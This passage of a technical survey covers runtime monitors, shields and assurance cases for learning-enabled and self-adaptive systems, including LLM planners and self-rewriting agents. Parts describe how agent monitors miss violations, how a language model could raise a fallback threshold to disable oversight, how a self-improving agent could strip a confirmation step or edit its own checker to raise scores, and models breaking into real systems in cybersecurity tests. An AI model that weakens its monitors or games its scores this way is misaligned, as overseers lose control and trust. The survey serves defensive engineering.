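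Some assumptions concern the distribution of inputs. Bensalem and colleagues define a classifier's failure rate relative to its operational profile, the distribution of inputs it meets in use, so a change in the profile can invalidate the rate even if each input is familiar. Suppose a delivery robot's pedestrian detector misreads 1 per cent of daytime images and 20 per cent of night images. If 5 per cent of its images are taken at night, its overall error rate is about 2 per cent. If the robot's owners move deliveries to the evening and that share rises to 40 per cent, the error rate becomes 8.6 per cent. A monitor that examines one image at a time would not detect this change, so engineers also need one that tracks the share of night images.

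A system needs a separate verdict for when evidence about an assumption is missing. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) classifies assumptions as established, violated or unknown, and counts missing or stale data as unknown. Otherwise a dead sensor, which reports no violations, would look the same as a working sensor that had found none. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies a similar principle to programs that AI agents write. An engine checks each assumption at every step and skips the rules that depend on an assumption that no longer holds. The agents are instructed to prefer a check that returns no verdict when in doubt over one that always passes.

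The methods common in practice are simpler. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed 34 respondents and found that the most common method was checking the values and ranges of variables (29 per cent), followed by monitoring requirements (21 per cent). The most common response to a violation was notifying a human operator (30 per cent), which helps only if the operator has time to act.

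### A temporal-logic rule on a short trace

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a NASA monitor for a neural network that steers an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. One of its rules forbids the aircraft to be near the right edge and pointing further right for more than ten consecutive seconds. A shorter version, with invented numbers, forbids the aircraft to be more than 6 metres right of the centreline and pointing right for more than three readings in a row. If p stands for "more than 6 metres right and pointing right", the rule in temporal logic is G ¬(p now and at the three previous readings).

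| Second | Metres right of the centreline | Heading | p | Readings in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 2° right | false | 0 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 1° right | true | 1 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 1° left | false | 0 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 2° right | true | 1 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 2° right | true | 2 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 2° right | true | 3 |
| 7 | 6.6 | 2° right | true | 4: violation |

The monitor needs only one counter, so engineers can verify it like any other small program. But it examines only the sequence that is happening, whereas a model checker covers every sequence the model allows. Up to the sixth second, the monitor can report only that no violation has occurred so far.

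The monitor also depends on its readings, which He and Schumann point out come from the system itself and cannot include the true position. In this rule, both values come from the neural network. If the aircraft is 7 metres right and the network reports 2 metres left, the count stays at zero. A satellite navigation receiver provides a second measurement of some quantities, but He and Schumann treat its measurements as unverified too. Zheng and colleagues therefore ask engineers to establish which variables a monitor can observe and under what conditions it can soundly detect a violation.

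### Unfamiliar inputs and false alarms

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The F-15 novelty detector, with its enclosing sphere, was an early example. A detector's miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs it flags. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

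Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 images, it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be true. At ten images per second, a false alarm would occur every two seconds on average, and an operator would soon stop responding. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1 per cent.

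Waiting for several alarms in a row helps if the unfamiliar condition lasts. If errors on successive images are independent, three consecutive alarms have a probability of 0.95³, or 86 per cent, in an unfamiliar condition and 0.05³, or about 0.01 per cent, in a familiar one. About 87 per cent of these triple alarms would then be true. However, errors tend to persist. For example, a strangely painted but harmless wall can trigger the detector for as long as it stays in view.

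Test results can hide the problem. If half the images in a test set are unfamiliar, 95 per cent of this detector's alarms are true, but the figure can fall below 2 per cent for the same detector on the road, where unfamiliar images are much rarer. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) evaluates monitors for a driving model that states its reasoning, but reports only the number of alarms on a test set with no safe cases, so every alarm is necessarily true.

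Real detectors may also do worse than 95 per cent. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that detectors at the time came close to random guessing as the images became more realistic. Methods have changed a lot since then, but some of the difficulty does not depend on the method.

### What familiar data cannot teach

A detector usually has to learn from familiar data alone, because nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several theorems about when such learning is impossible. The simplest obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as when an open doorway and a clean glass door give a laser the same readings.

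*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can be impossible even when normal and abnormal data do not overlap. Suppose a sensor has given the readings 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 in normal operation, and now gives 2.4. The earlier readings fit two explanations equally well: every value from 1 to 3 is normal, or 2.4 occurs only when a part is broken. More readings would narrow the gaps between known values but never close them all, so without further assumptions no amount of data is enough.

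A system can detect unfamiliar inputs if they are always at least a minimum distance from familiar ones. If that distance is more than 0.3, every value within 0.3 of a familiar reading must be familiar too. The detector accepts those values and flags everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects data. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how much data is enough, though the amount can be enormous. If ten well-placed readings cover one sensor's range, covering every combination of ten independent sensors takes about 10 billion.

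Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results if the probability density of familiar or unfamiliar inputs is sufficiently smooth. If the familiar inputs form a convex region and have a density, a detector can still learn, but no limit on the amount of data it needs can be set in advance. They suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks often have such properties. The detector therefore adds an assumption of its own to a safety argument. A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, for example, is hard to justify for a camera at dusk, since the light changes gradually.

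### NASA's centreline monitor

He and Schumann avoid part of this difficulty by testing the whole aircraft in simulation and turning the failures they find into rules. The aircraft's neural network, like TaxiNet, estimates position and heading from camera images. Because one simulated run down the runway takes about three minutes, their analysis program, SYSAI, builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. It favors tests that are likely to be most informative, especially those near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

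The analysis showed that success depended strongly on the time of day. The designers had trained the network on images taken at 9:00. It did even better around noon, but performance dropped after 14:00, when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, and the system effectively stopped working. He and Schumann turned this into a rule that permits operation only between 9:00 and 14:30. The rule is crude but easy to check, and the monitor does not have to recognise a shadow. The 14:30 limit seems generous, since performance began to drop at about 14:00.

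The system responds differently to dirt on the lens, for which the designers supplied two networks. The first performs better overall but fails when dirt covers certain parts of the image. The second is less sensitive to dirt. When the monitor detects dirt in one of those parts, it switches to the second network. If neither network is adequate for the conditions, it switches to a trusted fallback.

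Other rules check that the aircraft is on the right runway, that the network's estimates don't freeze or jump, and that the aircraft doesn't weave. The monitor tolerates short lapses in each rule to avoid too many false alarms. One rule limits how often the monitor itself may switch between components.

The rules are only as complete as the simulated tests. The study by He and Schumann also gives no miss or false-alarm rates for the monitor, so it shows how to derive and combine rules but not how reliably the combined rules work.

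### MoDALAS and its behaviour oracle

A harmless image may be more unusual than one that hides a pedestrian. *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Langford, 2022) therefore presents MoDALAS, which predicts how well the learned component will work in current conditions. The example is a rover that uses a neural network to detect people and vehicles on a construction site.

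Before deployment, an evolutionary search varies simulated rain, dust and glare to find many different conditions that produce each category of effect on the object detector. The categories depend on the detector's recall, the share of real objects it finds. A second neural network, the behaviour oracle, learns from examples of these conditions to predict the category of effect from a camera image.

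| Loss of recall | Category | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | Little impact | Continue as normal |
| 5% to 10% | Degraded | Slow down and keep further away from objects |
| 10% or more | Compromised | Stop |

The responses come from a goal model, a tree that breaks the system's overall purpose into measurable requirements. In one scenario, a passing truck raises dust. The oracle predicts degraded detection, and the managing system finds that the requirements for that category are not met. It lowers the rover's top speed to 0.2 metres per second and raises its minimum distance from objects to 1 metre. When the dust clears, the managing system restores the old settings.

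MoDALAS can also relax requirements within limits that engineers set. Suppose the rover should have a braking friction of 2 newtons, with a tolerance of 0.5. The score falls linearly from 1 at 2 newtons to 0 at 1.5 newtons, and the requirement counts as met if the score exceeds 0.5. This tolerance prevents sensor noise from triggering needless changes, but it also accepts friction just above 1.75 newtons. If braking force falls in proportion to friction, the stopping distance is up to 14 per cent longer, and any safety proof has to allow for that.

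Langford demonstrates MoDALAS through scenarios rather than measured accident rates. Tests of the oracles measured error rates, but used slightly different categories. The table shows how often the best-trained oracles chose the right category for street photographs with simulated weather.

| Weather | Harmless conditions | Conditions that hide pedestrians | Conditions that hide objects in general |
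|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 76% | 90% | 99% |
| Glare | 85% | 75% | 85% |
| Raindrops on the lens | 88% | 79% | 89% |
| Rainfall | 27% | 73% | 90% |

In rainfall, the oracle wrongly predicted trouble in 73 per cent of harmless conditions. A rover with this oracle would spend much of a wet day moving very slowly or stopped. An oracle trained on randomly chosen rain conditions recognised 72 per cent of the harmless ones, but correctly classified fewer than 5 per cent of those that hid pedestrians. The oracle is also a neural network without a proof, and it covers only the kinds of weather that engineers simulated.

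### A second loop that repairs the learner

Slowing down is a poor response to a change that lasts for months. Lifelong self-adaptation adds a second feedback loop that monitors the managing system, detects drift (a lasting change in the data), and retrains the learner. Gheibi and Weyns tested this approach in *Lifelong Self-Adaptation* (2022) on a simulated DeltaIoT network in which construction machinery periodically caused extra interference.

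The second loop runs once every 20 adaptation cycles. For each condition it has recorded, it stores an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. The loop passes the latest data through every autoencoder and uses a statistical test to compare the outputs with those for the stored data. If the new data match no recorded condition, the loop records a new one, trains an autoencoder for it, and fits a new packet-loss predictor. If they match a recorded condition, it updates the predictor with data from that condition.

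During 1,500 cycles with periodic interference, the best possible choices gave a median packet loss of 8.8 per cent. With an ordinary online learner, the loss was 19.6 per cent. The second loop lowered this to about 11.5 per cent, or 10.0 per cent when it could also choose between two types of learner. Retraining on all past data in every cycle worked about as well, but Gheibi and Weyns calculate that after 6,500 cycles, roughly six weeks, retraining would take longer than a cycle.

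Another test of the method used recorded data from gas sensors that aged over three years. A classifier trained once identified the gas correctly in 35 per cent of cases. One that kept learning was correct in 77 per cent, and one with the second loop was correct in 88 per cent. Whenever the loop detected a new condition, it prompted an operator to check a few of the most uncertain labels.

In a follow-up, *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems*, the system needed the operator. It sorted configurations into classes by packet loss and energy use, and chose from the class that its owners preferred. After a change in interference, most configurations fell outside the known classes. The second loop detected the new classes but could not determine which ones the owners would prefer. Packet loss averaged 38 per cent without an operator to rank the classes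 and 18 per cent with one, almost the same as with an ideal classifier. The benefit was clear in three of six orders in which the classes could appear. The simulator supplied the operator's rankings automatically, so the experiments leave out the delays and mistakes of a real person.

### Who checks the second loop?

The second loop can raise false alarms, miss drift, or install a worse predictor than the one it replaces. In the 2022 experiment it recorded 18 new conditions, two of them near the end, when the scenario added no extra interference. Gheibi and Weyns attribute these two to gradual changes that were large enough to matter, but a statistical test will sometimes flag a chance fluctuation. The system then chose configurations directly from the predictions, without a verifier to check them.

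A third loop could watch the second, but the same question would arise about the third. Engineers can end this chain of monitors with a part that is simple enough to verify. In DeltaIoT, a small program could compare measured packet loss with the limit and restore the previous predictor if the new one does worse. The program would not need to diagnose why the predictor failed. In a vehicle, where even one failure may be unacceptable, the simple part has to be a trusted fallback.

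Monitors can also fail in ordinary ways. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted services and too many alerts. It requires engineers to specify what happens in each case and to keep critical protection on the machine itself in case a remote monitor becomes unreachable.

Retraining the predictor also does not restore a proof that relied on the old conditions. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) addresses this for controllers computed automatically from a specification with explicit assumptions. If the system records a sequence of events that violates the assumptions, the method weakens them just enough to allow that sequence and keeps as much of the specification as possible. In the water tank, if the system measured an inflow of 3 litres per second, the method would raise the assumed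 limit from 2 to 3. A new shield would then stop the valve from opening above 90 litres instead of 93. This protects the tank from the next surge, but the first may already have flooded the room.

### Enough time to act

An alarm prevents harm only if the system can detect the problem, decide and recover before the harm occurs. He and Schumann's simulations treat 40 feet (about 12 metres) from the centreline as the limit. Suppose their ten-second rule starts counting when the aircraft is 6 metres from the centreline, and the aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second. If it points 2 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts sideways at 0.17 metres per second and takes another 34 seconds to reach the limit, so the alarm leaves about 24 seconds to correct it. At 10 degrees it reaches the limit in 7 seconds, before the alarm. A separate rule on large heading errors can cover this case if its time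 limit is short enough.

A monitor can give earlier warning by predicting violations. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes a monitor for drones that bounds every position the drone could reach over the next 5 to 20 seconds. Calculating these bounds in flight would take too long, so engineers calculate them beforehand for each range of speeds and accelerations and store them in tables. The monitor adds the stored displacement to the current position and checks whether the drone could cross a boundary or hit an obstacle. Baheri and colleagues claim overall safety only if the monitor identifies each violation before it happens and a verified backup controller can then avoid it. They also exclude other aircraft that can't be predicted or controlled.

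The monitor's own computing time also matters. *Drive the Thoughts* compares the response times of its monitors with the driving model's rate of ten plans per second. At that rate, a monitor that takes longer than a tenth of a second returns its result after the next plan is due. Some of the monitors are language models on remote servers, so their response times include the network connection.

The second loops in DeltaIoT are far slower. One that runs every 20 cycles may take about three hours to detect a change, and the loop in the follow-up checks every 100 minutes. These delays are acceptable if the network can tolerate losing some packets in the meantime, but not if a lost packet carries an intruder alarm.

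Checking more often shortens the delay but never removes it. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* notes that evidence from one instant does not show that an assumption holds throughout the next action. As in Simplex, engineers can allow for the largest change possible between checks. For example, if the taxiing aircraft never points more than 10 degrees off course, they can tighten the limit by 0.87 metres, the furthest it can move sideways between one-second readings. Periodic monitoring cannot protect an irreversible action, such as an insulin dose, if the assumption can fail arbitrarily fast beforehand. The system then has to choose an action that is safe even if the assumption is false.

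## Do these methods work for language-model planners and programs that rewrite themselves?

The shields and monitors described so far mostly check actions that engineers listed in advance, such as opening a valve or lowering a rover's top speed. A large language model can write a plan or program that is not on any such list. Engineers have begun to use these models for the analysis and planning steps of the adaptation loop, and some let the models change the loop itself.

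### A language model that runs a website

In *POLARIS*, Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this on SWIM, a simulator of a website under changing traffic. The managing system can run one to three servers and adjust a "dimmer", the probability that a page includes optional content. A new server takes a minute to start.

In POLARIS, a language model reads recent measurements, looks up similar past episodes, uses a statistical model to predict the effect of a change, and then proposes one. A fast, rule-based controller takes over when the response time exceeds 0.75 seconds and either starts a server or lowers the dimmer. A checker rejects any action that breaks a fixed limit, such as starting a fourth server. Occasionally, a second language model reviews the logs and rewrites the first model's instructions and thresholds.

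The table compares POLARIS with Cobra and PLA, two older planners that use explicit mathematical models. Utility is SWIM's overall score.

| Planner | Utility | Late responses | Optional content |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLARIS with GPT-5 | 5,445 | 6.2% | 95% |
| Cobra | 5,378 | 3.3% | 89% |
| PLA | 5,306 | 0.6% | 69% |
| POLARIS with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5,294 | 6.0% | 94% |
| The same without the second language model | 3,904 | 18.2% | 89% |

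The best version of POLARIS beat Cobra by 1.3 per cent, a small lead given that Pandey and colleagues took the figures for Cobra and PLA from an earlier study. POLARIS also had about ten times as many late responses as PLA, so PLA is the better choice for owners who care mainly about late responses.

The checker guarantees that there are never more than three servers, whatever the language model writes, but POLARIS doesn't guarantee any limit on late responses. A decision took 7.6 seconds on average. That delay matters little when a server takes a minute to start, but the average doesn't limit how long a single decision can take, so quick reactions depend on the fast controller. The second language model can also change the threshold at which the fast controller takes over. If it raised the threshold from 0.75 to 5 seconds, the fast controller would rarely take over. Engineers who want to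 prove something about this fallback have to prevent the model from changing the threshold.

### Open-ended actions and missing models

DeltaIoT has 4,096 options, few enough to list. An agent, here a language model that carries out tasks by giving commands to other software, can write any command. The text of a command is often not enough to determine whether it is acceptable. Deleting a file is harmless if the agent created it a minute ago, but not if it is the only copy of a customer's records.

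Engineers rarely have a model of everything a language-model agent's commands can affect. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that learns a probabilistic model from recorded runs and predicts whether the agent will reach an unsafe state, such as a stove left on with nobody nearby. A guarantee based on this model depends on future runs resembling the recorded ones.

A slow planner can also deliver a plan that is already out of date. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) discusses this problem for telecommunication networks in which several AI controllers share equipment. One controller may need more capacity just as another reduces it to save energy, although each decision was reasonable when it was made. The paper proposes storing each decision with its assumptions and rechecking the decision when an assumption changes. It also notes that predicting an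 action's effects in simulation does not settle whether the system should permit the action.

### A rule on each action

The Simplex approach of checking every command still works for agents, provided that engineers can write the rules and intercept every action. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. One example rule requires the user's confirmation for a money transfer if the recipient is not a family member. The check takes milliseconds.

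With these rules, a household robot agent carried out none of the hazardous tasks in a benchmark. Without them, it carried out up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules reduced its success rate on safe tasks only from 59 to 54 per cent. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark, so the result shows that the language can express suitable rules but doesn't show that engineers will think of them all. When a language model wrote the rules, they caught 71 per cent of the robot's hazards.

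AgentSpec checks a rule only when its triggering action comes up, so it can miss a violation that depends on what happened several steps earlier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, check the whole record of a run. One of their rules says that an agent must validate an intermediate result before using it:

G(use(x) → an earlier step validated x).

They found a violation in a recorded run in which an agent marked moving objects in dashcam video. The table gives a simplified version, where M is the agent's estimate of the camera's own motion.

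| Step | Action | Does it satisfy the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimate M | Yes |
| 2 | Use M to align two frames | No, because no earlier step validated M |
| 3 | Create a mask of the moving objects | Yes |
| 4 | Validate the format of the mask | Yes |

Each action is acceptable on its own, and the mask passes its format check. But if M is wrong, the mask may mark a pedestrian as background.

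VIGIL turns the record into a list of facts and checks them against the rule with a solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can all be true together. The rule requires M to have been validated before step 2. The only earlier step is the estimate, so the facts contradict the rule and VIGIL blocks step 2. Validating another file would not help, because x must stand for the same result in both parts of the rule. VIGIL can block an action only for breaking a prohibition or a precondition. If a rule requires something to happen later, such as deleting a temporary copy, VIGIL can check it only when the run ends.

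Li and colleagues compared four methods on 152 recorded runs. One method, Progent, turns the requirements into a list of permitted commands and blocks all other commands.

| Method | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms in 80 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| A language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run on average. A language model took 4.1 seconds of this to translate the written requirements into rules, and the solver took 0.27 seconds. A system could avoid most of this time on later runs by translating the requirements once and reusing the rules.

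If the runs are representative and independent, three misses in 72 are consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. VIGIL is therefore a useful filter, but it cannot rule out a violation.

In one of the missed violations, the agent ran a script that created an archive and deleted the original file without the required integrity check in between. VIGIL recorded only that the script had run. It treats anything absent from the record as not having happened, which lets it detect missing validations but also made it miss this deletion. Engineers could intercept every file operation instead, but the monitor would then have to identify which of many small operations make up an integrity check.

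The false alarms came instead from an incorrect rule, which the solver applied correctly. The requirement covered only bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies rules while the language model is still writing its action and found no violations on several benchmarks, though its method also depends on correct rules.

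### Plans that a model checker can verify

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking the language model for a complete plan in a restricted notation. The controllers that Arya and colleagues verified with PRISM are lists that average 17 to 46 rules. One rule permits any move that brings the robot closer to its next goal, avoids walls and obstacles, and cannot make the robot slip into the moving obstacle's path.

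If a list fails, the language model receives details of the failure and revises the list. In one case, the robot had to avoid the moving obstacle with a probability of at least 0.7, but the list achieved only 0.187. The feedback identified a rule that permitted a move with a 15 per cent chance of slipping into the obstacle. The language model then added a condition that excluded such moves on every map.

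The model's first draft passed on 76 per cent of random maps it had not seen, and the final list, after feedback and small automatic repairs, passed on 91 per cent. On maps with a shared layout pattern, the share rose from 43 to 89 per cent. No list passed on long Pac-Man games. At 50 moves, the permitted risk was only 0.009 above the lowest achievable, so even a good controller could fail. The system never uses a list that fails, so these failures reduce how often it can act but don't make it unsafe.

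The language model may write dozens of candidate lists for one set of maps. With repeated attempts, a statistical check would be more likely to pass an unsafe list by chance. PRISM avoids this problem because it calculates bounds rather than sampling, but its guarantee still assumes that the model of the map is exact. More generally, Zheng and colleagues recommend independent checks on a language model's output wherever engineers can specify what is correct. Verifying the language model itself is much harder because it is so large and its tasks are open-ended.

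### The Gödel machine

A program that rewrites itself could also rewrite its own checks. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the utility, such as the expected total reward over the machine's remaining life. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the current one.

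The value of leaving the program alone includes the gains from any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns one unit of reward per step. One rewrite takes 50 steps without reward, removes the proof searcher, and then earns 1.2 units per step, for a total of 1,140 instead of 1,000. But suppose that, after another 100 steps of searching, the current program would find a rewrite that also takes 50 steps and then earns 2 units per step. Leaving the program alone is then worth 100 + 850 × 2 = 1,800, so if the machine's axioms are true, it cannot prove that the first rewrite is useful. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls each proved change globally optimal.

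The machine may even replace its proof searcher, because the proof that justifies a change must account for the consequences of that change. But it must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements cannot be proved from a given set of axioms, and a real machine would also run out of time on many statements that can be. The guarantee concerns utility, so it covers safety only if the utility function includes safety.

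### Keeping the changes that score well

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that in practice, most changes cannot be proved beneficial. For example, whether a new testing tool helps a coding agent depends on how the agent's language model uses it. Their system instead relies on tests, combined with evolutionary search over an archive of agents. Each agent is a program that lets a fixed language model read and edit code.

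In each of 80 rounds, an agent reads its test logs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. When choosing the agent for each round, the search favours those with high scores and few descendants. The best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a second benchmark.

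The Gödel machine guarantees that every change raises expected utility if the axioms are true. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides evidence that an agent did well on certain tasks. This evidence is weaker than a guarantee because a score covers only what the tests measure. For example, an edit that removes a confirmation step before deleting files could raise the score by saving time.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many agents also makes that agent look better than it is. If 80 agents each have a true success rate of 20 per cent and take a ten-task test, the probability that at least one scores 50 per cent or more is about 93 per cent. Zhang and colleagues started with ten tasks but tested stronger agents on more, which reduces this effect.

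*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) identifies a further problem. A better validation score is not enough if the agent keeps enlarging the set of programs it can become. For example, under the VC bound used for DeltaIoT, with 10,000 independent examples and 90 per cent confidence, the possible gap between measured and true error grows from 25 to 63 percentage points as the VC dimension rises from 100 to 1,000.

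The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on the assumption that an agent that scores better at coding is better at improving itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. The system still estimates this productivity from tests.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept a change only if a statistical test confirms the improvement. They keep this test separate from the search for changes and limit the total risk of error over the whole sequence. For example, engineers could allow a risk of 2.5 per cent for the first test and halve it with each later test, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the tenth test would then need about 2.7 times as many trials as the first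 to confirm an improvement of the same size. The tests cover only the measured objective, so safety needs its own test.

*The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (Weyns, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system should redesign its own architecture when it meets conditions its engineers did not anticipate. It would test new designs in an isolated sandbox until one met the new requirements. But the sandbox needs a model of conditions that the system has only just encountered, so its tests are least reliable in the situations that call for a redesign.

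A system that relies on tests has no proof that rewriting its own checker is harmless, so it must not be able to modify the checker. Zhang and colleagues applied the same restriction to their agents' access to the archive and the selection of parents, and also used sandboxing and human oversight.

### What cheaper proofs change

During 2026, AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and wrote many of the proofs in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. Lean can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, and checking usually takes far less time than finding the proof. A language model could therefore supply a proof with each program it writes, and the managing system could reject any program whose proof fails. Proofs after every update, which often take too much computation today, would become more practical. The time needed to find a proof would still vary, so the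 system would have to keep running its old version or a fallback until one was found.

Even when proofs are easier to produce, engineers still have to write the specification. If they require only that a sorting program's output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies the requirement. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* describes a similar gap for agents, where a system that refuses every task satisfies any list of prohibitions. The paper therefore calls for specifying both what the system may do and what it must be able to do. It also gives a Lean-checked proof that a hierarchy of components meets its overall specification if each component and connection meets certain local conditions. Engineers would still have to prove that the real software corresponds to the components in the theorem.

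Finding proofs with less computation also does not show that the environment matches its description. A Gödel machine with a much faster proof searcher would find more provable improvements, but it would also draw false conclusions faster if its axioms about the environment were wrong. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of incidents in its cybersecurity tests describes models that broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation, although a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Engineers can test an assumption like this directly. For example, a separate program can try to reach an outside address before each run and cancel the run if it connects.

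## What evidence do certifiers and regulators require of a component that learns?

A managing system can reject a bad change automatically, but people decide whether the system may go into service. In aviation, medicine, nuclear energy and defence, they often base that decision on an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case can combine a proof about one part with tests of another, which suits systems with learning components because engineers can rarely prove everything about them.

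### An assurance case for a delivery robot

Suppose engineers claim that a delivery robot steered by a neural network always stops before it reaches a person standing in its path. They argue that the network may output any command, because a Simplex decision module checks each one and can switch to a braking controller. Their claim then depends on three smaller claims.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
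|---|---|---|
| The braking controller can stop the robot in time from every recoverable state. | A proof about stopping distances | The brakes achieve at least 1.6 metres per second squared. |
| The decision module passes only commands that keep the robot in those states. | Model checking of the module and a limit on its running time | The processor runs the module on schedule. |
| A second network detects every person standing in the path. | No misses in 3,000 test scenes | The robot's surroundings resemble the test scenes. |

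Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which represents claims as "goals", the reasoning that breaks a goal into subgoals as a "strategy", and evidence as "solutions". NASA (2024) outlines a similar argument for systems with a learned component, based on component specifications, assumptions about the environment, and an architecture that limits which components matter.

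None of the evidence in the table concerns the steering network, so the engineers can retrain it without changing the case. If they retrain the detector, the third claim has no evidence until somebody tests the new version, because the test on 3,000 scenes covered only the old one.

### How ENTRUST fills in the argument

A self-adaptive system changes its configuration many times after approval, and each change can make part of its assurance case outdated. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with a method called ENTRUST. Engineers write the case with placeholders that the managing system fills in during operation.

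One of their two test systems is an underwater vehicle that measures the ocean with several sensors. It has four requirements:

- Take at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres.
- Use at most 120 joules on the sensors per 10 metres.
- Among the configurations that achieve both, choose the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of energy use and travel time.
- If no such configuration turns up within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, reduce the speed to zero.

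Engineers can prove the fourth requirement, the stopping rule, before deployment because it doesn't depend on how well the sensors work. As in ActivFORMS, they model the MAPE-K loop as timed automata. They then use the model checker UPPAAL to prove the stopping rule and nine general properties of the loop. These results go into the assurance case at design time, along with evidence about the virtual machine that runs the automata. Every ENTRUST system can reuse that evidence.

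The first three requirements can't be checked yet, because nobody knows the sensors' future measurement rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that sensor A takes five measurements per second at 3 joules each, and that 90 per cent are accurate. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle gets 22.5 accurate measurements per 10 metres from A alone. Then A slows to three measurements per second. Sensor B, which is switched off, could take four per second at 2 joules each. The managing system updates its Markov model, and the model checker PRISM evaluates the options. In the table, accuracy falls to 80 per cent at 3 metres per second, and the cost is the energy in joules plus 100/speed.

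| Configuration | Accurate measurements per 10 m | Energy per 10 m | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 2 m/s | 13.5 | 45 J | not allowed |
| A at 1.2 m/s | 22.5 | 75 J | 158 |
| A and B at 2 m/s | 31.5 | 85 J | 135 |
| A and B at 3 m/s | 18.7 | 57 J | not allowed |

The system switches B on and keeps its speed. It completes the case for the new configuration by putting PRISM's results into the placeholders for the first three requirements. It stores each version so that an auditor can later see why the vehicle made a change. Where the rules require human supervision, an operator can read the case before approving a major change.

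The second test system trades foreign currency using services from outside suppliers. At least 90 per cent of its workflows must succeed, with a total response time of at most five seconds. If a workflow needs three services that each succeed independently 97 per cent of the time, about 91 per cent of workflows succeed. If one service drops to 95 per cent, the workflow success rate falls to 89 per cent and the system has to find another supplier. If it can't find one within two seconds, it skips the order. Here too the engineers prove this fail-safe rule in advance and leave the running system to establish the other results.

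Calinescu and colleagues built both systems and generated an assurance case for each. The vehicle was a simulation with three sensors, and its controller ran on a computer similar to those in mid-range vehicles. The two prototypes are good evidence that the method works in quite different fields, but the method's designers did the work themselves, and two prototypes can't show how often a generated case would be wrong.

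The cases also have gaps. The formula for the vehicle's stopping rule requires only that a plan with zero speed *eventually* follows once analysis has taken more than two seconds, with no deadline for the actual stop. The method assumes that the underlying vehicle software and the requirements are correct, and the evidence for the model checkers is testing and a long record of use. Neither system contains a neural network, and the only learning is in the estimates that feed the Markov models. A network that changed its own weights would need a separate placeholder, for instance for a check that the weights are still inside a verified region.

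### Reopening a claim when its evidence expires

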